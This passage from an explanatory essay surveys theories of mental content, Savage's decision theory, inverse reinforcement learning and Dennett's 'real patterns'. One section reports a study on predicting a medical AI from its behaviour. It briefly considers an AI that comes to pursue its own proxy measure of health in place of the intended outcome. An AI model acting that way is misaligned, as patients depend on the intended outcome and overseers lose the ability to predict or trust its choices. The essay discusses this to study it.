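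A causal link rules out the exchange of Nana and Rex, and it explains why Jones's thoughts are about H₂O and his twin's are about XYZ. But the searching machine's map varies with the yellow patch in the picture and the signals from the camera as well as with the position of the cheese, so causation alone doesn't determine which of these the map represents. We can also think about things that have never affected us, such as the number 125 or next year's harvest. Lewis thinks that causal theories of reference often work, but less often than philosophers now suppose. He prefers to include causes in the descriptions we associate with words, as in "the tree that experts call an elm".

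According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories, or teleosemantics, hold that the contents of mental representations depend at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use the representations. On most versions, these functions come from natural selection or learning. A mechanism in a frog's brain may have the function of detecting flies, because earlier frogs that had it caught flies and survived. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the mechanism misrepresents the pellet as a fly. Teleological theories therefore offer an account of error, and they also address what *ought* to happen, as Kripke's sceptic demanded.

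PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* names indeterminacy as the main objection to these accounts. A frog's ancestors survived because they caught flies, but also because they caught food and snapped at small dark moving things. These were the same events in their surroundings, so it isn't obvious which of the three the mechanism that triggers the frog's snapping has the function of detecting.

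The best-known test of teleosemantics is a story that the American philosopher Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, an exact duplicate of Davidson forms. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house and starts writing philosophy. He has Davidson's policy, functional organisation and internal structure, but no ancestors and no past. If functions come only from a history of selection or learning, Swampman's states have no functions and so, on this theory, no content. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of content found that this case was the main obstacle to their accepting teleosemantics.

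Several supporters of the theory answer that Swampman doesn't exist, and that a theory of real organisms needn't cover him, any more than a theory of water needs to cover XYZ. Peters argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (2014) that this reply fails because we can make the same objection using only real organisms. A bolder reply is to accept that Swampman has no thoughts at first, and to explain away our intuition that he does by pointing out that we can predict his behaviour perfectly well by treating him as if he did. But anyone who gives this reply needs an independent reason to care more about ancestry than about what Swampman can do now.

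Causal theories can allow Swampman some thoughts while ruling out others. His states would vary with the water in front of him as Davidson's would, so on an informational theory he can think about water as soon as he can see it. But no chain of speakers connects him with Aristotle, so if thoughts about Aristotle require such a chain, he can't have them. Denying him thoughts about Aristotle is less strange than denying him thoughts altogether.

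Lewis proposes that some things are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. He thinks an interpretation should, as far as possible, both make a thinker's theory true and choose natural referents. This counts against an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries in some situations and cats in others. It also favours addition over any rule that matches addition up to a limit and gives 5 beyond it, wherever the sceptic sets that limit.

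But naturalness doesn't always decide the question. In the world of Nana and Rex, the exchanged interpretation makes "cat" mean "dog" and "chases" mean "is chased by", and these meanings are just as natural as the ordinary ones. In a larger world, most exchanges would turn ordinary relations into miscellaneous lists of pairs, and Lewis's rule would exclude them. If H₂O and XYZ are also equally natural, only Jones's contact with one of them can explain why he means that one. So naturalness is probably best combined with causation.

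None of these additions is an intrinsic property of the thinker. A causal link connects Jones with water, a selection history concerns his ancestors, and naturalness is a property of H₂O.

### Content that comes from experience

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality think these theories all have the wrong starting point. Horgan and Tienson (2002), as *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* explains, hold that phenomenal character alone determines one kind of content, which is found throughout our mental lives. They reject the common picture on which what an experience is like and what a thought is about are independent, so that pains and itches have a feel but represent nothing, while beliefs represent things but have no feel of their own. On their view, when something looks round to you, representing roundness is part of what your experience is, not a separate thing that a law of nature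 happens to link to it.

Other thoughts may get their content indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, the phenomenal intentionality theory holds that every state with content is either an experience or suitably related to experience.

The American philosopher Brian Loar, one of the first to use the term "phenomenal intentionality", approached it from the thinker's own point of view. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, he argues that phrases like "that there is water nearby" don't fully capture how someone thinks of a thing. They mainly capture shared concepts and what those concepts refer to, and they leave out how the thing strikes the thinker in perception. So when Jones and his twin look at a glass of clear liquid, they may conceive of it in exactly the same way, though a reporter would describe their beliefs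 differently. If Swampman has Davidson's experiences, then from his first moment he conceives of the world as Davidson does, which agrees with most people's reaction to the story.

John Searle, another American philosopher, draws a related distinction between ink marks, which mean something only because people read them, and thoughts, which have meaning without a reader. Block reports that Searle calls the meaning of thoughts "intrinsic" and attributes it to the causal powers of the brain, or of anything with equivalent powers. Meaning that is intrinsic in this sense doesn't come from an interpreter, but it could still reduce to relations among parts, which Leibniz's sense of "intrinsic" would rule out. Most causal theorists agree that thoughts don't need readers, so they can accept Searle's distinction while disagreeing with him about where the meaning comes from.

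The strongest argument for phenomenal intentionality uses the problems of the other theories:

1. Some of our thoughts have definite contents. When Jones thinks of a cat, he isn't thinking of a cherry, and he knows this.
2. Roles, causes and selection histories leave it open which of several contents a thought has.
3. What it is like to think of a cat differs from what it is like to think of a cherry.
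4. The best explanation of definite content is therefore that phenomenal character determines it.

Pautz quotes George Graham, Horgan and Tienson as concluding that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally". The argument is attractive because it explains how Jones can know what he is thinking without investigating his ancestry or the chemistry of water. But its second step requires showing that the other theories fail even in combination, and there may be no further fact to settle the remaining doubts about the frog and the cheese. White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, supports phenomenal intentionality but calls earlier claims that it solves the problem "largely programmatic". He tries to supply the details for perception. Attention and the way we group what we see both change what an experience is like, and he argues that they thereby help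 determine its content. For instance, six dots in a row can look like three pairs if we move them slightly.

Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that the theory extends much further. If phenomenal character determines content, two thoughts can't differ in the relevant content without differing in what they are like. They argue that Horgan, Tienson and Graham haven't established that content and phenomenal character match in this way even for beliefs based on perception, and they see reason to doubt it for non-perceptual states.

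### Whether experience could choose an interpretation

Suppose that Jones pictures a cat whenever he thinks "Nana is a cat". If we say the picture shows that he is thinking of Nana and not of Rex, a sceptic about reference will ask why the picture counts as being *of* a cat. Lewis makes the point by imagining "noetic rays" with which the mind grasps things directly, and asking why having Nana in the grasp of these rays should be better than holding her in our hands. If Putnam can reinterpret "causes", he can also reinterpret "grasps" and "experiences". If a believer in phenomenal intentionality objects that experience really does present cats, whatever the word "experience" means, a causal theorist can make the same objection about causation.

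A defender can answer that the two cases differ. A causal link is distinct from reference, so we need some reason to think that the link produces the reference. But if presenting a round thing is part of what an experience is, the experience doesn't need an interpreter to give it that content. This would rule out some of Putnam's interpretations. However, this answer depends on the claim that experience has content by its own nature, which Bailey and Richards question. The permutation argument gives us no independent reason to believe that claim.

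Even if we grant that claim, experience can't settle everything a thought is about. The look of a cat may be enough to rule out that Jones is thinking about cherries or Rex. But if Nana has a perfect lookalike, swapping the two cats wouldn't change Jones's experience, and only his history with Nana makes his thought about her. Similarly, Jones's experience of H₂O is the same as his twin's experience of XYZ, though their thoughts are about different liquids. Defenders of the claim usually accept that the surroundings determine this part of content, and claim only that experience determines the rest.

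Quaddition is a harder case for them because it concerns what Jones himself means by "plus". Kripke objected that even if meaning addition were a special experience, with a feel as distinctive as a headache's, Jones couldn't work out from that feel what to answer when asked for 68 + 57. A defender may reply that the experience of understanding, unlike a headache, already includes a grasp of the rule. But the defender must then explain how a single experience can settle an unlimited number of answers, and Jones's experience of thinking "plus" seems no better able to do this than his dispositions.

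If experience fixes the reference of every word for how things look, sound and feel, Putnam can use only exchanges that leave these appearances unchanged. He can't exchange cats with cherries, but he can still exchange electrons with protons, since neither looks like anything, provided that he also reinterprets "charge", "mass" and "causes". Ketland's theorem also kept relations among observable things fixed and let the others vary. So if Ann is to think about electrons and not protons, something besides the character of her experience has to determine this, and the obvious candidates are causation and naturalness.

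## How far choices determine beliefs and desires

Even if we knew what each of Ann's thoughts was about, we would still have to find out which of them she believes, how firmly, and what she wants. Her choices depend on her beliefs and desires together, which is why behaviourists could not define either on its own. Decision theorists ask more precisely whether we could work out both how confident she is and how much she wants each result if we knew every choice she would make between options with uncertain results.

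### Savage's theorem

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently explained how a bet can reveal a degree of belief. Suppose Ann has to name a price for a ticket that pays £100 if a certain horse wins, and Jones then decides whether she must buy the ticket at that price or sell it to him. If she thinks the horse has a 25% chance, she should name £25, because Jones could make her overpay if she named a higher price and sell for too little if she named a lower one. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this with letting one child cut a cake and another choose the first slice. The method assumes that the value of money to Ann rises in proportion to the amount, which is roughly true only of small sums.

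The American statistician Leonard Savage did without that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He used the word "act" for anything that has a definite result in each possible state of the world. A bet on a race is an act, the states are the possible winners, and the results are the payouts. Savage proposed seven axioms for preferences among acts, including these three:

- Ann can compare any two acts, and if she likes *g* at least as much as *f*, and *h* at least as much as *g*, she likes *h* at least as much as *f*.
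- Results that two acts have in common don't affect which she prefers. If she would rather win £100 on horse A than on horse B, she would also rather win it on A or C than on B or C.
- She ranks results in the same order in every state. If she prefers £100 to £50, she does so whichever horse wins.

Savage proved that if Ann's preferences obey all seven axioms, there are a probability *p* and a utility *u* such that she likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when:

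Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*))

Here *f*(*s*) is the result of *f* in state *s*, and each sum runs over all the states. Baccelli explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) that only one *p* fits, and that we can replace *u* only by *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. This replacement changes the unit and the zero point, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Savage's proof needs infinitely many states, but similar theorems cover finite cases.

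### The same bets from different beliefs

The theorem gives a unique probability only if the utility of a result doesn't depend on the state. Savage's axioms don't guarantee this. The third one in the list requires Ann to prefer £100 to £50 in every state, but the extra £50 may matter more to her in some states than in others. Let *q* be any other probability that, like *p*, is above zero in every state. Then:

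*p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] *u*(*f*(*s*))

If we replace *p* with *q* and multiply the utilities in each state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), every act keeps its expected utility, so all the preferences stay the same.

Suppose there are two states, rain and dry weather. Ann gives each a probability of 0.5, while Jones gives rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.2. Jones will bet as Ann does if Jones's utilities equal Ann's multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for rain and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for dry weather.

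| | A bet on rain | A safe prize |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility if it rains | 10 | 6 |
| Ann's utility if it is dry | 4 | 6 |
| Ann's expected utility | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 |
| Jones's utility if it rains | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Jones's utility if it is dry | 10 | 15 |
| Jones's expected utility | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |

Ann and Jones both choose the bet on rain, and they would make the same choice on every other bet about the weather. But Ann thinks there is an even chance of rain and values a prize equally whatever the weather, while Jones is fairly confident it will rain and values a prize four times as much on a dry day.

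Tsakas (2022) gives a more realistic case in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. An illness has paralysed a woman's husband, and she privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is willing to pay at most $10,000 for the policy. She would value money far more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If she valued it equally either way, her maximum price would imply that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. But at that price she stands to gain $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose $10,000 if he recovers, so her choice also fits a 10% belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers.

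*A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with stating the difficulty in full. Savage admitted to Aumann that it was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

It isn't even clear which prizes we should treat as having a constant value. *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates this problem with currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen if it rains and 200 yen if it doesn't, and Ann doesn't mind whether she bets on rain or on no rain to win a dollar. If we treat dollars as having a constant value, her probability for rain is a half. If we treat yen as constant, she values a bet that wins 100 yen if it rains as much as one that wins 200 yen if it doesn't, so she must think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, which makes her probability for rain two thirds.

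Baccelli points out that we can even give everyone who obeys Savage's axioms the same probabilities and attribute all their differences to utility. Bets also can't distinguish someone who is certain it won't rain from someone who doesn't care what happens to them if it does. They reveal desires better than they reveal beliefs. For any state that matters to Ann, the rescaling preserves the order of the results and of the gaps between them, so we can still tell whether she would gain more by going from £50 to £100 than from £100 to £150.

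Some decision theorists reply that it doesn't matter which probabilities we use, since they all predict the same bets. Tsakas answers that we often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. For instance, the husband's employer may want to know what his wife really expects before renewing his contract.

### Choices other than bets

Ann and Jones agree about every bet on the weather, but they may act differently if they can make dry weather more likely. Suppose each will receive a prize that doesn't depend on the weather. Jones, unlike Ann, has a reason to try harder for dry weather when the prize is larger, because prizes are worth more to him on dry days. Drèze proposed separating belief from desire by using choices like these, in which people can influence the state of the world.

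This works only if we restrict how utilities depend on what people do. A manager can make a profit more likely by working harder, but the extra work also lowers her utility. Baccelli shows that if both probabilities and utilities may vary from act to act, changes in one can offset changes in the other, so different combinations of the two again fit the manager's preferences.

Tsakas has a different method for finding the wife's belief. The husband enters a drug trial, and the organisers tell his wife that he has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so her bets about the pill reveal her probabilities. Suppose her bets show that she would give the placebo a 25% chance if he recovered and a 56.25% chance if he didn't. These must average to 50%, so she must now give recovery a 20% chance overall (0.2 × 25%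 + 0.8 × 56.25% = 50%). She therefore gives a 5% chance to his taking the placebo and recovering. Dividing this by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, which is the chance of recovery she gave him before the trial.

The method assumes that she believes what the organisers tell her and doesn't care about the pill for its own sake. Her choices don't prove either assumption, but both are much safer than assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband can walk.

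### Planners and rewards

Savage's theorem applies only to people whose choices are consistent. Real people miscalculate, forget and give in to temptation, so an observer has to find out both what they want and how well they pursue it. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that the observer knows a person's complete policy and so can predict everything the person will do.

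Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent's policy π into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner *p* is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skills and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits π if *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that (*p*, *R*) fits π. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

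At least four pairs fit the policy of the searching maze machine:

| Planner | Reward | What the machine would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Competent (*p*) | *R*, high for reaching the cheese | It wants cheese and takes the best route to it |
| Perverse (−*p*) | −*R*, low for reaching the cheese | It hates cheese and always does what is worst by its own standards |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | It follows a fixed rule and wants nothing |
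| Short-sighted | 1 for each move the policy prescribes, 0 for any other | It wants only to make these very moves |

The perverse planner does with any reward function what the competent planner would do with its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we give the perverse planner −*R*, the two minus signs cancel and the machine heads for the cheese. Watching it in more mazes can't exclude this pair, because the perverse planner with −*R* makes the same moves in every maze as the competent planner with *R*.

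The result matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. The regret of a helper's policy is how much less the agent gains than it would have under the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that if every reward function remains possible, any policy the helper follows will have at least half the greatest possible regret on at least one of those functions.

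However, two belief-desire pairs may describe the same agent. Suppose a machine stores a number for each place in its maze and heads for the place with the highest number. We would normally call the numbers rewards, but we could call them costs and say that the machine perversely seeks the greatest cost. The machine is the same under both descriptions. The perverse pair describes a different agent only if cheese is bad for that agent in some way that doesn't consist in how it chooses, perhaps because reaching the cheese distresses it.

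Other pairs are more troubling. A chess player who loses every game may be a poor planner who wants to win, or an excellent planner who wants to lose by exactly these moves. These descriptions seem to fit different people, but we couldn't tell which is true of him even from a complete record of the moves he would make in every position.

### Why the simplest account isn't enough

A natural response is to prefer the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

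1. Any pair that fits the policy lets us work out the policy, simply by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. We can construct the indifferent and short-sighted pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so these pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so the perverse pair is about as simple as the competent one.
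4. A sensible account of a human being is probably more complex than any of the silly ones, because it must also specify where the person falls short of rationality and by how much.

The first three steps are close to mathematical facts, though they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible account in a single character, but they would first need to know which account was sensible.

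The fourth step is a conjecture. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. To describe what those people wanted, we would have to specify how large this effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found that participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

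The conjecture is less convincing for the maze machine. The shortest program for its policy is probably a search for the cheese, so the sensible account may be as simple as the silly ones, but simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them. Lewis's preference for natural properties would help a little more. Wanting to make one particular list of moves is an unnatural goal, much as quaddition is an unnatural rule, so the preference would count against it. But wanting to avoid cheese is as natural as wanting to reach it, so the preference wouldn't decide between those two.

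In practice, we judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we didn't learn these from observation alone. They call them *normative* assumptions.

### Charity

Lewis (1974) supplied assumptions of this kind in his account of Karl, a man whose mind we must work out from the physical facts. Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires us to attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour reasonable. If Karl's arm goes up, for example, we should take him to want something and to believe that raising his arm will achieve it. Lewis's Principle of Charity also requires us to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have if we had learned from his experience by the same methods and started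 with the same basic values.

These principles rule out the perverse and indifferent planners, which make Karl's behaviour senseless. They also help with the insurance example. The doctors' evidence suggests that the husband is unlikely to recover, and most of us would value money more if someone we loved could share it. The charitable interpretation is therefore that his wife thinks he has a low chance of recovery, not a 90% chance.

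In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that three people with different values would charitably interpret the same woman, Karla, in three different ways. To judge whether her beliefs fit her evidence, an interpreter also needs to know what she takes her evidence to be, which is already a fact about her mind. They think Lewis therefore has to begin with decision theory, and that Davidson does too.

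In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter must work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. He later suggested that the interpreter start with which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. The interpreter first uses many such preferences to identify the speaker's word for "not both", which can be used to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then calculates which sentences the speaker believes, and finally chooses meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

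Davidson and Lewis both relied on a decision theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem. In Jeffrey's theory people have preferences among propositions, not Savage's acts. But even perfectly consistent preferences don't fix Karla's probabilities. If we give utility 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, we can replace *p* and *u* by:

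*p*′(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × (1 + *c* *u*(*X*))

*u*′(*X*) = *u*(*X*) / (1 + *c* *u*(*X*))

The number *c* can have any value that keeps 1 + *c* *u*(*X*) above zero for every proposition. The order of the utilities and the product of each proposition's probability and utility stay the same. Suppose Karla gives *X* a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1, and *Y* a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.2. If *c* is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.6 for *X* and 0.55 for *Y*. Her preferences therefore don't determine which of the two she thinks more likely. If she holds a sentence true when its probability is above 0.5, they also don't determine whether she holds *X* true, so Davidson's interpreter doesn't know which sentences to interpret as true.

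Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's own example is less persuasive. They compare the proposition that Karla will have a successful career and it will snow in London with the proposition that she will have one and it will snow in Copenhagen. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two have the same utility, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number and can't reverse their order. The uncertainty affects only propositions that she values differently. It disappears if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, because *c* must then be zero. But few people's desires are like that.

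According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, every existing theorem of this kind leaves Karla's beliefs open, demands more consistency than real people have, or starts from preferences that an interpreter couldn't discover from physical facts alone. They assume that there is a fact about which proposition Karla thinks more likely. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy, as in what he calls the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he thinks that if a great deal remains, we haven't yet found all the principles of interpretation. He can also use everything inside Karl's head, so theorems about choice alone don't refute him.

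A charitable interpreter, who assumes that an agent wants what we would want, will also misinterpret a strange agent that really does want to lose at chess. Lewis can avoid this error only by saying that the best interpretation is true by definition, or by finding some other physical fact about the agent that counts against the charitable interpretation.

### Designing more revealing environments

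Uncertainty about what an agent wants is easier to resolve when it arises only because we have seen the agent in one place. If a maze has a single corridor with cheese and a bell at the far end, a machine that goes to the end may be seeking either one. We can find out which by moving the bell and watching where the machine goes.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments and assume that the agent always acts in the best way for its own rewards. In this setting *R* lists the reward for being in each state. If the agent always follows its policy π, each row of the table *P*_π gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the others, and *P*_a gives the chances if it takes action *a* instead. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell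 had shown that π is the best policy exactly when, for every action *a*:

(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

The last two factors give the long-run value of starting in each state, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The formula therefore requires that the agent could never do better by taking a different action for one step. Each observed policy rules out the reward functions that break this condition, and observing the agent in a second environment rules out more.

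Suppose we know the agent's worst place, A, and its best, B, and give them values of 0 and 1. To find the value of a third place, C, we build an environment with two doors. One leads to C for good, and the other leads to B with probability *q* and otherwise to A. If the agent chooses C when *q* is 0.5, C is worth at least 0.5, and we try 0.75 next. Each experiment halves the range, so ten locate the value of C to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can arrange any transitions between the states, the number of experiments needed to find the whole reward function is small and grows only logarithmically.

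Choices still leave two things about an agent's rewards undetermined. First, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change any choice. A reward function of (1, 2, 3, 4) is therefore equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and it doesn't matter which we use. Second, an agent that values every state equally could make any choice, including those an agent with real preferences would make, so no experiment can rule out indifference.

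Amin and Singh's method removes the uncertainty that comes from observing too little behaviour, but only if the agent acts in its own interests. In every experiment, a perverse agent that hated cheese would go through the same doors as a competent one that loved it. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains even with an unlimited number of experiments.

### The medical AI

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict a competent agent in a situation where nobody has seen it act. Their agent is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to get a good outcome (*Y* = 1) as often as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, *Z*, which is either 0 or 1. They assume the AI is *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of each treatment on the patients it has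 treated.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes *Z* at 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the AI might be using. Each model divides patients into five equally common types and specifies what would happen to each type. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome of treatment 0 and the second is the outcome of treatment 1.

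| Type of patient | Usual *Z* | Usual outcomes (both models) | Outcomes with *Z* fixed at 1, first model | Outcomes with *Z* fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The models agree on everything anyone has observed. But once the second drug fixes *Z*, treatment 1 is better in the first model and treatment 0 is better in the second. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI uses can't predict which treatment it will choose.

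The observer can still set limits on each treatment's advantage over the other. The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose *Z* is already 1. With treatment 1, all of them have good outcomes, which adds 0.4 to the average. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60% may do well, so the average must lie between 0.4 and 1. With treatment 0, only half of the 40% have good outcomes, so the average must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both limits are above −1, the lowest possible value, so the observations are informative, but both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

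Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this reasoning. When the AI has no further information about individual patients, the observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if, for some other decision *d*:

E_*d*[*Y* | *z*] *P*_*d*(*z*) − (E_*d*\*[*Y* | *z*] *P*_*d*\*(*z*) + 1 − *P*_*d*\*(*z*)) > 0

Here *P*_*d*(*z*) is how often the variable already has the value *z* when the AI chooses *d*, and E_*d*[*Y* | *z*] is the average outcome in those cases. The first term is the worst result *d* could have, and the expression in brackets is the best *d*\* could have. The theorem is most useful when the intervention produces a condition that was already common, because fewer outcomes are then unknown. If 90% of patients already had *Z* = 1, and all of them did well with treatment 1 but only a third with treatment 0, the difference would be 0.9 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5, and the observer could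 rule out treatment 0.

Seeing a grounded AI act in more environments can only narrow the limits. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI is told that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data. But these are limits on prediction from a sample of the AI's behaviour. Its complete policy includes what it would do for patients taking the second drug, so anyone who knew that policy would know which treatment the AI preferred and could reject the model in which the other was better.

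Some beliefs are harder to detect. Suppose that half of patients recover whether or not everyone is given a treatment. An AI may believe that the same patients recover either way, or that the treatment saves half of them and harms the other half. If it cares only about the average outcome, neither belief gives it a reason to prefer treating everyone to treating no one. To find out which it believes, we could offer to sell it a test that shows in advance how each patient would respond. It would have reason to buy the test only if it held the second belief.

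All these inferences assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has come to pursue its own measure of health, *Y*\*, instead of *Y*. If *Y*\* is good in at least 90% of the cases where *Y* is good, the limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits fall to −1.

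## Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that there may be much less behind choices than people usually assume when they infer desires from them. On his view, a mouse wants cheese if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it wants cheese and will act sensibly to get it. Philosophers call this interpretivism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be best interpreted as having it, given one's behaviour and situation.

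### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act reasonably on them. Suppose you throw a brick at someone and want to predict whether he will duck. From the physical stance, you would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. From the intentional stance, you only need to assume that he sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit him.

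Dennett thinks such predictions work because they pick up a real pattern, and he tests whether a pattern is real by how much it shortens a description. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, each row having ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Stating this rule takes far fewer bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) than the 900 needed to list the colour of every dot.

Suppose a fault gives one in a hundred of the 900 dots the wrong colour. We can send the rule and the positions of the nine wrong dots, at ten bits each. If one dot in ten is wrong, listing the 90 positions would take 900 bits, as many as the full list, but an efficient code needs only about 420. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule doesn't shorten the message. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that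 description.

His larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. In principle, about 10^13 cells could form a computer that copies itself, and we could program such a computer to play chess. To predict the computer's next move, someone who knew only the rule for cells would have to follow trillions of them through a few hundred thousand steps, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could look for a good move. This prediction might fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

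By this test, both maze machines want the cheese. The short description "it takes the shortest route to the cheese" covers almost all of the table machine's 1.5 × 10^58 entries, regardless of how the machine produces its moves.

### How this differs from logical behaviourism

Logical behaviourists hoped to translate "Ann believes it will rain" into a sentence about what Ann would do. Dennett instead attributes many beliefs and desires to Ann together, because a description of her behaviour without them would be much longer. He therefore doesn't need to define belief without mentioning desire, or desire without mentioning belief. His account also allows for mistakes. If Ann absent-mindedly leaves her umbrella at home, a strict behavioural definition of her belief fails, but her behaviour as a whole can still fit the pattern of someone who believes it will rain.

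A drawback of this view is that there may be no fact about which of two patterns is the right one. Dennett imagines two people who predict the behaviour of a woman named Ella from different accounts of what she believes and wants. One expects her to order the steak and the other expects the lobster. Each is sometimes wrong and puts it down to noise, but over the years both do far better than chance, and neither can improve their own account by studying the other's successes. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that no deeper fact decides between them. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, whereas Dennett's interpreters make conflicting predictions about what Ella will do next.

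Ella's complete policy would determine what she orders, but it might not determine which orders reflect her desires and which are slips. So even someone who thinks behaviour is all there is to a goal can't assume that behaviour always determines a single goal.

Fodor thought that the patterns in our behaviour need a further explanation. He held that beliefs are structures in the brain, and that the pattern we see is a blurred view of a cleaner one inside. Dennett replies that order can arise without an orderly process behind it. He made pictures with similar black bars by starting from blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly recolouring small groups of dots to match the majority in each group. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, but nothing in the bird represents them. Natural selection or training could likewise produce a creature that behaves as a cheese-seeker would, without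 a separate part that stores the goal.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is a realist about beliefs, and proposes a stricter test. On this test, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. This seems to exclude Putnam's rock, because the list matching the rock's conditions to a machine's states gets longer with every step.

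### Shimi's argument

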